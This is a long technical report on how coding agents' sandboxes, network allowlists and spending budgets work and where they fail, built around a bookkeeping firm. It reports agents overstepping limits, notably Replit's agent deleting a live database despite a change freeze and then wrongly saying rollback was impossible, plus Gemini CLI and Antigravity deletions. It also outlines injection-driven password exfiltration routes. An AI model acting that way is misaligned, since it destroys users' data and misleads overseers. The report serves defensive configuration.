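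According to the University of Vermont's guide, the most common mistake is assuming that Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts everything. Anthropic advises running the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or the company's separate sandbox package to restrict the file tools and helpers too.

Codex applies its sandbox to built-in file operations as well as to commands. This removes one weakness of the simpler sandbox in Commey's tests, which left the file tool outside. But Codex still has gaps, because MCP servers, connected apps and browser control have separate controls (OpenAI, *Permissions*, version of 2 July 2026). Codex always asks before an MCP call that the tool labels as destructive, but this rule depends on the tool's developer having labelled the call accurately.

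Network access differs more than the table shows. A sandboxed command in Claude Code can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program that checks each site's name against a list of allowed sites. The list starts empty. In manual mode, the harness asks the user when a command needs a new site. In auto mode, a second model reviews the sites along with the command. In the mode that bypasses permission prompts, Claude Code allows unlisted sites unless the customer has locked the list, so an agent with an empty list can still reach the internet.

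By default, Codex blocks network access for commands. If the customer turns it on, commands can connect to any site, because the list of permitted sites is a separate feature that is also off by default. The agent's web search works even while commands are offline, so text from the web can still reach the model, though by default the search returns pages from an index that OpenAI maintains rather than from live sites.

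On Windows, the strength of the network block depends on how Codex is set up. Wiesen describes an early version that used settings to point programs at a dead address, but programs could ignore those settings. The current version uses firewall rules, which require administrator rights to set up. Codex still offers a fallback that doesn't need those rights, but OpenAI says the fallback's network isolation is weaker.

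### When the sandbox cannot start

If Claude Code can't start its sandbox, it runs commands without one. The sandbox can easily fail to start on Linux, because it requires two extra packages, and Ubuntu 24.04 and later block one of them, bubblewrap, until an administrator adds a rule. The sandbox doesn't run on native Windows at all, so a firm with Windows computers would have to run Claude Code inside WSL2, Microsoft's Linux environment for Windows, to use the sandbox.

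In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that if the sandbox is unavailable, Claude Code displays a warning and continues without it. The October guide describes the same fallback but doesn't mention the warning. A setting called failIfUnavailable makes Claude Code exit instead, and a firm that relies on the sandbox should turn it on. Permission rules still apply without the sandbox, but the firm may have made them permissive because it expected the sandbox to be there.

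A command can also run outside a sandbox that is working properly. If the command fails inside, the model can request to rerun it outside, which normally needs separate approval. The customer can turn these retries off.

Anthropic suggests testing the sandbox by asking Claude to create a file in the user's home directory, which should fail unless the customer has made that directory writable. The user has to ask Claude rather than type the command into Claude Code, because commands the user types usually run outside the sandbox.

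Codex also uses bubblewrap on Linux, which replaced its earlier Landlock sandbox in version 0.115. If bubblewrap is missing, Codex tries a bundled substitute, and it warns the user at start-up if the substitute can't create the isolation it needs. According to the July documentation, Codex refuses to run a command on macOS if the system can't enforce the chosen policy. On Linux and Windows, it refuses combinations of read and write rules that the available sandbox can't enforce.

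The Codex sandbox may not work inside a Docker container. In that case, OpenAI advises customers to use the container as the boundary and run Codex inside it with full access. The agent can then reach whatever the customer has made available in the container.

In a local Cowork session, code runs in a virtual machine. If the machine can't start, shell commands and code fail with a "workspace unavailable" message, but the file and web tools keep working. The agent could still read client A's invoices and edit the summary, but it couldn't run a script to compare them.

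### Originals and copies

A local agent works on the customer's own files, while an agent in a vendor's cloud container normally works on a copy, so its mistakes don't affect the originals until someone brings the results back.

OpenAI runs Codex cloud tasks in containers that have no access to the customer's computer or to unrelated data. During set-up, the container can use the internet to install software and can hold passwords or keys that the customer has configured. Codex removes the passwords and keys before the agent starts, and the agent then works offline unless the customer allows internet access. Anthropic's cloud version of Claude Code keeps the customer's Git credentials outside the container. When the agent sends its changes back, a separate service checks that they are going to the agreed branch and only then adds the real credential.

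OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* (version of 3 June 2026) describes a feature, still in testing, of the company's kit for building agents. The developer lists the files and folders that a run should start with, and the kit copies them into a fresh workspace, which can be on the developer's own machine, in Docker or with a hosting company. If the developer mounts an online storage folder instead of copying files from it, the agent may be able to change the originals.

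Having the agent work on a copy would protect the bookkeeping firm if the agent deleted everything in client A's folder. But someone would have to check the results before copying them back, and if the bookkeeper edited the original ledger during the run, the two versions would differ.

Copying a folder to a cloud container also changes what the vendor receives. The vendor gets the whole folder, including files the agent never opens, whereas a local agent sends the vendor the contents of the files it reads.

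Cowork's cloud sessions combine the two arrangements. Code runs in a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers, but the connected folder stays on the user's computer, and the agent requests files from it through the desktop app. When a file tool saves to that folder, it changes the firm's original. The agent can't reach the folder when the desktop app is offline.

### Client B's ledger and the bank password

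Suppose the bookkeeper opens /work/client-a in each product, and the agent, either by mistake or because it has been hijacked, writes a script that searches for client B's ledger and the bank password.

In Claude Code with its default settings, the script can read and change both files once the bookkeeper approves a command, even if that command doesn't mention client B. With the sandbox on, the script can still read both files but can't change either. The Edit tool could change client B's ledger if the bookkeeper approved that edit.

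In Codex's workspace-write mode, the agent can also read both files, but it needs approval to change them by any route the sandbox covers. Read-only mode still lets the agent read the other clients' files. Its main effect is that the agent needs approval even to save client A's summary, so the bookkeeper would soon be tempted to switch modes.

In Cowork, a script running in the cloud can't reach client B's ledger or the password file on the firm's computer. The file tools can't open them either, as long as the bookkeeper has connected only client A's folder rather than all of /work. A Codex cloud container that holds only client A's papers has no copy of either file.

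The firm can restrict reading in both coding agents, but it has to configure this itself. In Claude Code, a permission rule that denies reading client B's folder applies to both the Read tool and sandboxed commands. The firm would need rules covering every other client's folder and the password file. A broader option, blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories, stops sandboxed commands from reading home directories, mounted drives and other places that hold user files. Whether it covers a top-level folder such as /work may depend on the computer, so the firm should test this by asking the agent to open a harmless file in another client's folder.

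OpenAI introduced permission profiles as a test-stage replacement for Codex's older modes. A profile is a named set of file and network rules. One of OpenAI's examples suits the firm almost exactly. It denies reading across the whole disk, then allows access to the workspace and the system files that common programs need, and it blocks access to the temporary directories. The standard workspace profile is less strict, so the firm would have to write and select this one.

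Codex version 0.170.0, released on 18 November, fixed a bug that could make permission updates and child threads lose existing sandbox restrictions, according to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects OpenAI's announcements. The notes list no change to the default file or network access between late October and that date.

Profiles also don't combine with the older settings. If any configuration file that Codex loads still contains the older sandbox setting, or the bookkeeper starts Codex with the older command-line option, Codex normally ignores the selected profile and applies the older mode. The firm could write a profile that protects client B's ledger and then make the ledger readable again by starting Codex with its usual command, if that command includes the older option.

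## How a run budget is enforced

A run budget is harder to enforce exactly than a directory limit. The kernel can check whether a file is inside the nominated directory before the agent opens it, but the harness can't calculate the cost of a model call until the model has finished its reply. A run with a $20 budget therefore tends to stop slightly above $20, and in some set-ups well above it.

### What a budget can count

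| Unit | What the harness counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Tokens multiplied by a price, plus any fees in the harness's price list | Bills from outside services that a tool calls |
| Tokens | Text the model reads and writes | Price differences between models and kinds of token, and all other fees |
| Model calls | Requests to the model | The size of each request |
| Steps | Round trips from model to tool and back | The size of each request and the cost of the tools |
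| Elapsed time | Time on the clock | How much the agent spends per minute |
| Processor time | Time a processor spends on the agent's commands | The model's own computing, which happens on the vendor's servers |

Outside services are the largest gap in budget enforcement. Suppose client A's invoices arrive as scans, and the agent sends them to a text-recognition service that charges $0.05 a page. The service bills the firm separately, so the harness won't count the $20 charge for 400 pages unless a developer adds it to the meter. A simpler remedy is to limit the number of calls to the tool, since 100 one-page calls can't cost more than $5. Amazon Web Services (AWS), a large cloud provider, recommends such a limit in *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* (version of 19 June 2026). AWS notes that a tool call incurs two charges, one for the service and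 one for the tokens the model uses to read the result.

Some money budgets do include the vendor's own extra fees. Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents on its servers, lets customers set a budget for each session. According to Anthropic's *Session budgets* (version of 23 September 2026), the total covers model tokens, web searches at $10 per thousand and running time at $0.08 an hour. Anthropic calculates this total at public list prices even for customers with a negotiated discount, so their bill may come in below the budget.

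In Claude Code and the Agent SDK, the dollar figure is an estimate that the software computes on the customer's machine, normally from a price table that Anthropic bundles with each version. Anthropic's *Track cost and usage* (version of 23 November 2026) warns that the estimate can differ from the bill when prices change. On 30 July 2026, for example, OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). A harness still using the old price would have counted five times the real cost and stopped a run with a $20 budget after $4 of actual spending.

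A token budget doesn't need a price table, but it counts cheap and expensive tokens alike. Docker's *Budget* (version of 24 November 2026) describes the limits in Docker Agent, the container company's program for running agents. Docker Agent counts fresh input, cached input and output equally towards its token limit. Vendors charge much less for reading cached input, which makes up most of each prompt in a long run, so the token count can rise much faster than the bill.

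Codex counts differently. In June 2026 a contributor to its code, rka-oai (2026), in *[codex] track and remind shared rollout budgets*, proposed a budget that counts only output and uncached input. The customer can weight the two differently, and both weights default to 1.0.

The names of these settings are easy to confuse, and a customer who sets the wrong one has no run budget. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Rollout Token Budgets in Codex CLI* that Codex already had a setting called token_budget, which controls how much text a single model call may take up. Docker Agent has two settings called max_tokens, one for the whole run and one for the length of a single reply.

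A time limit also has to specify how time is counted. Docker Agent adds up the time its agents spend working, so time spent waiting for the user doesn't count toward the budget. If eight sub-agents work in parallel for ten minutes, the total should be 80 minutes. Anthropic's running-time charge counts overlapping work only once, so the same work comes to ten minutes.

### From estimate to stop

A complete budget check takes six steps, which the harness repeats for every model call:

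1. **Estimate.** The harness works out what the next call could cost. It can count the tokens in the prompt, but it can only set a maximum for the reply.
2. **Check.** It compares the run's total with the budget. A strict harness adds the estimate first.
3. **Call.** It sends the prompt to the model.
4. **Meter.** The vendor's server reports how many tokens the model read and wrote.
5. **Settle.** The harness converts the tokens into money and adds the amount to the total.
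6. **Stop.** Once the total has reached the budget, the harness starts no further calls and reports which limit ended the run.

Anthropic's platform compares what a session has already consumed with the session's budget before each model request, and Docker Agent checks between turns. Neither estimates what the next call will cost, so a call that starts one cent below the budget runs to completion.

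Checking the budget during a reply would be difficult because the Agent SDK has only a placeholder for the number of output tokens until the reply ends. A harness could count the words as they arrive and cut the reply off, but the customer would then have paid for an incomplete answer. Docker also wants to keep the check out of the code that streams the model's replies.

### How far spending can pass the budget

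The possible overshoot follows from the order of these steps. Let $B$ be the budget and $c$ the most that one call can cost. If the agent makes one call at a time, the harness starts a call only while the total is below $B$. The last call adds at most $c$, so

$$\text{spending} < B + c$$

Now suppose up to $n$ calls can run in parallel, for example because the agent has started sub-agents. The total includes only finished calls. When the last call starts, the total is still below $B$, and at most $n$ calls are in progress, including the new one. Each of them can add up to $c$:

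$$\text{spending} < B + nc$$

The meter may also lag. If charges reach the total after a delay $L$, and the run spends at most $r$ per minute, then finished calls worth up to $rL$ are missing from the total at the time of the check:

$$\text{spending} < B + nc + rL$$

If the most expensive call costs $0.60, a single agent on the bookkeeping firm's $20 budget stays below $20.60. With eight calls in parallel, the ceiling is $20 + 8 × $0.60 = $24.80. If the meter also lags by ten minutes while the run spends $0.50 a minute, the run can spend another $5, raising the ceiling to $29.80, nearly 50% over budget.

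Most runs will end well below these ceilings. A run would reach $24.80 only if eight calls of the most expensive kind were in progress when the budget ran out. Anthropic describes the same limit for its session budgets as one model request per thread, where a thread is the main agent or a sub-agent. In its example, a session with a budget of 50 cents stops at 53 cents.

The overshoot is largest relative to the budget when the budget is small. In *Why --max-budget-usd Is Not a Hard Cap*, Ozmen gave Claude Code a budget of $0.05 and asked for a 5,000-word essay. Claude Code wrote the whole essay in one reply, which cost $0.152, about three times the budget. This was a single trial, but the result matches the first formula, because the harness could not check the cost until the only call had ended. The same essay would have exceeded a $20 budget by at most 15 cents.

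The value of $c$ is easy to underestimate. Prompts grow during a run, so the calls made as the budget runs out tend to be the most expensive. A call can also trigger paid tools. In *Budgets*, a tutorial on Anthropic's website, Avilla (2026) gave a research agent a budget of $0.10, and the agent stopped after spending $0.12. It had made 11 tool calls, including ten web searches that a script written by the model appears to have launched together. Ten searches cost $0.10 at Anthropic's list price, so search fees probably made up most of the bill, although Avilla writes that the budget counts only token costs. An estimate of $c$ should include every fee that one call can trigger.

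### Reserving the cost in advance

A harness can remove the overshoot by setting aside the worst-case cost of a call before starting it. Suppose the next prompt has 100,000 tokens at $3 per million, and the harness limits the reply to 20,000 tokens at $15 per million. The call can cost at most $0.30 + $0.30 = $0.60. The harness starts it only if

$$S + R + w \leq B$$

Here $S$ is the cost of finished calls, $R$ is the money reserved for calls in progress, and $w$ is the worst-case cost of the new call. When the call finishes, the harness replaces the reservation with the actual cost. No call can cost more than its reservation, so spending never exceeds $B$. A slow meter no longer causes overspending, because the money stays reserved until the charge arrives.

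The guarantee depends on correct prices and a firm limit on the length of each reply. The harness also has to check the balance and reserve the money in one indivisible operation. Otherwise two sub-agents could both see the last $0.60 and both spend it, much as another process can swap a folder for a link between the check and the use. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) offers a mitigation based on affine types in the programming language Rust. A program can use a value of such a type at most once, which suits a share of a budget that only one call may spend.

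Reserving money for calls in progress can leave part of the budget unused. Suppose finished calls have cost the firm $15.30, and seven calls in progress have reserved $4.20. An eighth call would bring the total to $20.10, over the $20.00 budget, so the harness refuses it. If the seven calls then cost only $0.10 each, the run has spent $16.00. A harness that ended the run at the refusal would leave $4.00 unused. A better one would wait for the seven calls to finish and then continue, which leaves less than $0.60 unused but slows the agent down near the end. A shorter maximum reply would make the reservations smaller, but it might cut off an answer the agent needs.

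Anthropic and Docker don't describe reservations in their products. They advise customers to leave some headroom, and the second formula shows how much. To keep eight parallel calls within $20, the firm would set the budget at $15.20. This lowers the budget by $4.80 on every run, even if the agent never makes eight expensive calls at once.

### Sub-agents, retries and fresh starts

If every sub-agent had its own $20 budget, an agent could multiply its budget by starting more of them. Docker Agent therefore charges spending by all the agents in a run to the same budget. Anthropic's session budgets work the same way, with no separate limits for individual threads. In Claude Code, spending by sub-agents also counts towards the run's budget. From version 2.1.217, once the run reaches its budget, Claude Code blocks new sub-agents and stops those still running in the background.

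A shared budget limits the total, but parallel calls still increase the overshoot. Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, reports from Anthropic's documentation that the defaults allow up to 20 sub-agents at once, in up to three layers below the main agent. If the main agent and 20 sub-agents each have a $0.60 call in progress, a run with a $20 budget can cost up to $32.60.

In the Agent SDK, the `usage` field counts only the main agent's tokens, while `total_cost_usd` also includes the cost of sub-agents. A developer who bases their own budget meter on `usage` could miss most of the spending in a run that delegates its work.

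Retries are a common way to overspend. Khan collected 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which agents overran a budget or had none, each with a quotation from a user or maintainer. In the typical retry loop, each attempt costs a few cents and the total reaches thousands of dollars before anyone notices. The cases come from 18 software ecosystems, so the problem isn't confined to one product. How often it happens can't be determined from the collection, since nobody knows how many runs went well.

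A run budget stops a retry loop inside a run, but it doesn't stop other software from restarting the run. When a one-off Claude Code run reaches its budget, the program exits with an error code. Scheduling software often treats any error code as a failure and runs the job again. If the firm's scheduler allows three retries, the job can spend four budgets, or $80, and may fail in the same place each time. The scheduler should treat the budget error differently from a lost connection.

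Budgets can also start again from zero when a conversation continues:

- In Claude Code, spending from earlier runs doesn't count when the user resumes a conversation (Anthropic's *CLI reference*, version of 24 November 2026). In the Agent SDK, the command that clears the conversation also restarts the budget.
- Docker Agent keeps its count in memory. If the server restarts, the count starts again, even if the agent picks up a stored conversation.
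- Anthropic's session budgets keep the whole cost of the session. A customer who changes the budget has to set it above what the session has already consumed.

Step limits have a similar gap. An application can send more messages to the Agent SDK during a run. If a message is still waiting when the agent reaches its step limit, that message starts a new turn with a new step count.

### A spending cap above the runs

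Suppose the firm has 200 clients and reconciles each client's accounts in a separate run at the end of the month. With a budget of $20 per run, the firm could spend up to $4,000 without any run exceeding its budget. If a scheduling mistake starts each job twice, it could spend up to $8,000.

With Anthropic's scheduled agents, a customer can attach a budget to a deployment, a standing set-up that starts sessions automatically. The platform copies the budget to every session, so it limits what each session spends but not what the deployment spends in total. Avilla therefore describes the session budget as an addition to the spending limits that cover a whole workspace or organisation.

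The firm should set the higher cap based on what runs usually cost. If a typical reconciliation costs $3, the month's work comes to $600. A monthly cap of $1,000 would leave room for some difficult clients and stop the faulty schedule long before it spent $8,000. A cap of $4,000 would never interrupt legitimate work, but it would let the faulty schedule spend nearly seven times the normal amount.

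The overshoot formulas also apply to the higher cap, where $n$ is now the number of calls in progress across all runs. If all 200 runs start together and each has one $0.60 call in progress, spending can pass the cap by $120 even if the meter updates instantly. Starting the runs in small groups reduces the overshoot.

AWS recommends limits per cycle of the agent's loop, per task and per day. It also recommends slowing requests as the day's spending approaches its limit, so that a busy but healthy service keeps working. It reserves abrupt stops for individual runs that are out of control. Slower requests reduce $r$ in the formula, so less spending goes uncounted when the meter is late. On OpenAI's platform, customers can get a similar effect from rate limits, which restrict the number of requests or tokens per minute. OpenAI's *Rate limits and spend* recommends using them alongside spending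 alerts, since alerts don't restrict usage.

### Which controls stop work and which send an alert

Vendors use words like "budget" and "limit" both for controls that stop work and for controls that only send a message.

| Control | Version read | Covers | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, --max-budget-usd | 24 November 2026 | One scripted run | The run stops |
| Anthropic's Agent SDK, max_budget_usd | 23 November 2026 | One call to the SDK | The run stops with an error |
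| Anthropic's session budget | 23 September 2026 | One session on Anthropic's servers | The session pauses |
| Docker Agent budget | 24 November 2026 | One session | The run stops |
| OpenAI spend alert | 24 August 2026 | A project or organisation, monthly | OpenAI sends a notification and requests continue |
| OpenAI hard spend limit | 24 August 2026 | A project or organisation, monthly | OpenAI rejects further requests |
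| AWS AgentCore Policy | 19 June 2026 | Whatever the customer's rules cover | The gateway blocks the request |

All the run budgets in the table are off until the customer sets them. Claude Code's option works only in print mode, in which a script starts the program with an instruction and collects the answer. A bookkeeper who opens Claude Code and types into it can't use that option, so the firm would need a scripted run or a spending cap on the account.

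OpenAI's *Spend limits* explains that the amount a customer enters stops spending only if they also switch on "Enforce a hard limit". OpenAI then answers requests above the limit with error 429 until someone raises the limit or the next month begins. Enforcement isn't instantaneous, so spending can slightly exceed the limit. This excess is the $rL$ term of the formula, but OpenAI gives no figure for the delay.

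Programs often wait and retry after error 429, because it can also mean too many requests per minute. Retrying doesn't help when the cause is a spending limit, so a harness should first read the detailed code in the error message, which identifies the cause. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* lists four spending causes: the project's limit, the organisation's limit, a ceiling assigned by OpenAI, and an empty prepaid balance. In ChatGPT workspaces, OpenAI also offers limits per user, which can stop one employee before the organisation has used up its shared credits.

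The effect of OpenAI's spending limits has changed over time. In May, Willison (2024), in *Managing your work in the API platform with Projects*, welcomed a new monthly cap because OpenAI promised to reject requests above it. Later, a post in the forum thread *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project* described the monthly budget as a soft threshold that didn't stop requests. In another thread, *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, a customer reported spending $1,800 on a project with a $1,000 cap, and other users disagreed about whether the cap had ever been a hard limit. OpenAI doesn't confirm these customers' reports in the threads, but its changelog lists hard spend limits as a new feature on 22 July 2026, which fits the complaint that customers had lacked them. A firm can check its own account by setting a very low limit on a spare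 project and seeing whether requests fail.

AWS tells customers to check budgets before each call rather than rely on alerts afterwards. An agent can spend a great deal before someone reads a billing alert from the cloud account. AWS also recommends putting the check outside the agent's own loop, so that a prompt injection can't make the agent skip it. AgentCore Policy applies the customer's rules at a gateway that the agent's requests pass through, but the customer has to write those rules, so the hard stop isn't on by default.

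### When the meter fails

If the harness can't determine what a run is costing, it can either stop the run (failing closed) or let it continue (failing open).

Anthropic's session budgets fail closed. The platform won't create a session with a budget if any of its models has no public list price. If such a model comes into use later, the platform can pause the session. The customer can then continue only by removing the budget, not by raising it, and can't add another budget to that session. The customer therefore has to either abandon the work or continue without a spending limit.

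Docker Agent fails open when it doesn't know a model's price. It shows a warning but adds nothing to the money total for that model, and the warning is little use on an unattended run. The customer can enter the price or add a token limit, which works even when prices are missing. Docker Agent doesn't apply its budget check to agents it runs through another company's harness.

If Claude Code crashes, its final cost report may show zero for a run that had spent $19. A firm that adds up these reports to enforce its own monthly cap will then undercount. Anthropic suggests recovering the total from an earlier report, but a single scripted run has no earlier report, and its remaining records don't show the output tokens or the sub-agents' usage. The cautious solution is to record a crashed run as having spent its full $20 budget.

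A firm loses little if a broken meter stops a reconciliation run that can wait until morning. A shop whose agent answers customers all day might accept a short period without a meter, as long as a second limit on tokens or time still applies.

### What happens to half-finished work

Suppose the agent has entered 40 of client A's 80 invoices in the ledger when the run reaches its budget. The harness makes no further model calls, but the 40 entries stay. A command that is already running may still finish. Docker Agent, for example, doesn't interrupt a tool that has started.

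With the Agent SDK, the firm receives an error and a cost figure but no final answer, so it has no summary of which invoices the agent entered. The firm can resume the session with the earlier conversation intact, and the new call has a new budget.

Anthropic's hosted sessions pause instead, and keep their files and conversation. In Avilla's demonstration, the research agent had written nothing when it reached its $0.10 budget. Avilla raised the budget to $5.00, and the agent continued by itself and finished its report, having spent $1.83 in total. During a pause, the session still accepts results from tools that were already running but rejects new instructions, so the bookkeeper would have to raise or remove the budget to ask what the agent had done so far.

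A budget stop in Docker Agent is final. The program reports which limit ended the run, and the customer has to edit the configuration to raise it. When a run reaches the separate step limit, the program offers to continue.

Reaching a spending cap is more disruptive than reaching a run budget because the cap affects every run that draws on it. If the firm has 30 reconciliations in progress when OpenAI starts rejecting requests, all 30 can stop partway through. Each harness receives a server error and may not save its work properly.

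A warning before the limit might help a model save its results and leave a note about what is missing. Codex reminds the model how much of its budget remains, by default after each tenth, and aborts turns once the budget is gone. The reminders are only text in the prompt, and rka-oai's tests checked that they appear, but not whether they help models finish their work better.

The firm can make interruptions less harmful by having the agent write the new entries to a separate file. A script could then copy them into the ledger only when all 80 are there and the totals agree with the bank statement. The agent should also keep a list of the invoices it has finished. If a run stops after entering 40 invoices directly in the ledger and a second run starts from the beginning, client A's books will contain those 40 invoices twice.

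## What harm remains when both limits hold

Suppose the bookkeeping firm's limits work as configured. The agent can write only to /work/client-a, and the run stops at $20. The agent can still read files outside that directory, as the Claude Code and Codex sandboxes allow by default. Within those limits, it can delete client A's papers, send out the bank password, make a payment through the bank portal, or leave a file that does damage when the bookkeeper opens it.

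### Deleted and altered files in client A's folder

One mistaken cleanup command could delete a year of invoices. The firm therefore saves a copy of the folder, called a snapshot, before each run and restores it if something goes wrong.

The snapshot has to be somewhere the agent can't write. Git normally keeps the earlier versions of a folder's files in a subfolder called .git. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* (version of 7 June 2026) says that Codex makes this subfolder read-only, so a sandboxed command can't destroy the history. Claude Code's sandbox protects less of it. In the guide of 21 October 2026, Anthropic lists only Git's configuration and its hooks (scripts that Git runs automatically) as protected. A command that empties client A's folder could therefore also delete most of the history, so a firm that uses Claude Code should keep a copy elsewhere.

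Altered files are harder to notice and restore than deleted ones. A bookkeeper will notice an empty folder the same day, but may not notice two swapped digits in the March ledger until the annual accounts. If the firm keeps snapshots for 30 days, every remaining copy will contain the wrong figure by then. Even if an older copy exists, restoring it discards the correct entries made since.

The firm can catch such errors earlier by comparing the files before and after each run. OpenAI recommends that programmers review the differences and save versions frequently so they can undo changes in small pieces. A bookkeeper could use a script that lists every changed ledger entry and checks the new total against the bank statement. The check won't catch two errors that cancel out, or a payment entered under the wrong supplier.

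### A password sent to a stranger

If the limits don't restrict what the agent can read, an instruction hidden in an invoice could still make it send the bank password to an attacker, in a run that costs a few cents.

The firm needs to block the agent from reading the password file and to set up a network allowlist, which names the only sites the agent may contact. Only the allowlist protects Client A's own papers, because the agent has to read them to do its job. Those papers probably contain bank details too.

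An allowlist has to cover every tool that can reach the internet. Claude Code's WebFetch tool, for example, runs outside the sandbox. Unless a permission rule prevents it, a hijacked agent could put a password into a web address and use WebFetch to open it. The site's owner could then read the password in the server's log.

The list also limits where the agent can send data, but not what data it sends. Anthropic's proxy checks the site's name and by default doesn't look inside encrypted traffic. If the firm allows a file-sharing site because one client delivers invoices through it, an attacker with an account on that site could have the agent upload the password there. Commey's broker failed twice in this way.

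Network rules based on names are weak for the same reason as file rules based on names, which is that what a name points to can change. Whoever controls a site's name can make it lead to a different machine. Both vendors' proxies refuse names that lead to local addresses. This matters on a rented cloud server, where one such address can supply login credentials to any program that requests them. OpenAI acknowledges that its check reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, because an attacker may be able to change the address between the check and the connection.

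### A valid login used for the wrong purpose

Suppose the firm wants the agent to download bank statements and gives it a login for the bank's portal. The directory limit has no effect on the bank's server, so the agent can order a payment there in only a few steps, without changing any local files.

Claude Code can hide real passwords from sandboxed commands. The command receives a placeholder, and when it contacts a permitted site, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real password. A hijacked script that copies the placeholder gets nothing useful. This takes some setup because the proxy has to decrypt the traffic to make the replacement. For passwords stored in files, the feature works only on Linux and WSL2. On macOS, Claude Code blocks the file instead. The customer can also hide just part of a file by describing what the password looks like. If the description matches nothing,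 commands can read the real file by default, so the customer should change that setting to block the file.

Hiding a password from a hijacked script keeps the script from stealing it, but the script can still misuse it. If the script sends a payment order to the bank, the proxy inserts the real password as usual, and the bank sees a valid request from its customer. The firm needs a credential with fewer permissions, such as a login that can view statements but not make payments. The bank enforces that restriction on its own server, so it holds even if every control on the firm's computer fails. If the bank offers no such login, the firm could require a second person to approve each payment, or have the bookkeeper download the statements by hand.

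Codex can also send approval requests to a second model, which checks them for data theft, attempts to find credentials and destructive actions. According to OpenAI, this reviewer denies requests that it rates as critical, and an unreadable verdict counts as a refusal. However, it checks only actions that need approval. It would not check a command that overwrites client A's invoices, because that command stays inside the sandbox. Review of a payment made through a connected banking app may depend on whether the app's developer labelled that function as having side effects. The reviews also add extra model calls to the firm's usage.

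### A file that the bookkeeper opens the next day

An agent can also do damage after its run has ended. Suppose it leaves a spreadsheet in /work/client-a that contains a macro, a small program stored in the document. The next morning, the bookkeeper opens the spreadsheet and allows the macro to run. The macro has the bookkeeper's access rather than the agent's, so it can change client B's ledger.

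The vendors block the most direct versions of this. Anthropic lists files inside the writable folders that sandboxed commands still can't change, including Claude Code's own settings, the scripts that a terminal runs when it opens, and the settings of some code editors. The customer can't lift this protection with a permission rule, only by turning off all of the sandbox's file restrictions. Such a list covers only files that a program is known to run automatically, so it can't include an ordinary script or spreadsheet that the agent names itself.

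Customers can also create this problem themselves by exempting certain commands from Claude Code's sandbox, which is useful for tools that don't work inside it. Docker Compose, a common candidate for exemption, reads its instructions from a file in the working folder that the agent is allowed to edit. If the agent changes that file and then runs the exempted command, the command follows the new instructions with the user's full access.

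Someone should review what the agent has written before anyone runs it, though a bookkeeper probably can't judge a Python script by reading it. Accepting only the file types the job requires would be more practical. For the reconciliation, the firm could take a plain table of entries and reject scripts and documents with macros. The bookkeeper should import the table as text, because spreadsheet programs may otherwise execute formulas hidden in it.

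None of these checks helps if the harmful part is ordinary information. An agent misled by a forged invoice might write a payment list with the wrong account number for a supplier. The bookkeeper then pays the attacker using an otherwise harmless file. The firm has to compare new account numbers with details it already holds or telephone the supplier.

### Three reported deletions

The best-known incidents involving agents and lost data happened in 2025. The verdicts in the last two rows assume a $20 run budget and a directory limit that an operating-system sandbox applies to shell commands.

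| | Replit, July 2025 | Gemini CLI, July 2025 | Google Antigravity, reported December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | A live company database | A user's project files | The contents of a drive |
| Recovery | Restored by rollback | None reported | Incomplete |
| Would a directory limit have prevented it? | No | Perhaps | Yes, if it named only the project folder |
| Would a run budget have prevented it? | No | No | No |

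Replit is a platform on which an agent writes and runs software for the user. Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software businesses, was trying it out when the agent deleted a live database. According to Fortune (2025), the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, but this evidently didn't prevent the agent from running the command that deleted the database. The agent later generated an explanation that it had panicked, but this text from a language model is poor evidence of what caused the deletion.

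A directory limit would not have stopped Replit's agent from deleting the live database, because the agent reached it through a connection it was meant to have. A run budget would not have stopped it either, since deleting a database takes very little work. The missing control was a separation between the test and live databases. If the agent's credentials had worked only on the test database, the same command would have destroyed nothing of value. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and announced that Replit would separate the two databases automatically.

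The data could be restored because Replit kept earlier versions, although the agent had told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin wrote in a post quoted by LatestLY that the rollback worked, and Vanlightly's *Remediation* gives the same account. Fortune describes the recovery as manual, which may only mean that Lemkin started it himself. According to NDTV, Masad said that Replit's backups allow a one-click restore. A customer should therefore test the restore procedure before an accident, and should not ask the agent that caused the accident whether recovery is possible. However, a Replit rollback affects the whole development environment, including edits the user made, according to a description quoted by The Stack.

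A few days later, Vanlightly came across the case of Anurag Gupta, who was experimenting with Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, and had asked it to move his files into a new folder. By Gupta's reconstruction, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. Each file it moved then took the missing folder's name and overwrote the one before.

In Gupta's account, the new folder was supposed to sit beside the old one. A sandbox that allowed writing only in the original folder would probably have refused the moves and saved the files, but only because Gupta happened to ask for a folder outside the original one. If Gupta had asked for a subfolder, the same mistake would have destroyed the files without breaking the limit. In either case, a snapshot would have allowed the files to be restored, and a harness that checked whether the new folder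 existed before moving anything would have prevented the loss.

The Antigravity case is the clearest argument for a directory limit. A user of this Google coding tool reported that the agent deleted the contents of an entire drive after he asked it to clear a project's temporary files. If the operating system had confined the agent's commands to the project folder, the rest of the drive would have survived, but the agent could still have deleted the project itself.

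The Gemini CLI and Antigravity accounts each come from a single user, and no independent investigation has confirmed the details. The three cases can't be used to estimate how often agents delete data, because users rarely publicise runs in which nothing goes wrong. They show that an agent can delete data without an attacker being involved, and that the cost of running a deletion has little to do with how much data is lost.

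### Why spending is a poor measure of harm

The price of a command depends mainly on how much text the model reads and writes to produce it. Suppose the bookkeeping agent's prompt has reached 20,000 tokens, and the model replies with a command of 100 tokens. At $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the call costs

$$20{,}000 \times \frac{\$3}{1{,}000{,}000} + 100 \times \frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$0.0615$$

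A call costs about six cents whether the command lists client A's invoices or deletes them. A $20 budget would pay for 325 such calls. If the firm lowered the budget to five cents to prevent the deletion, the agent couldn't read the bank statement either.

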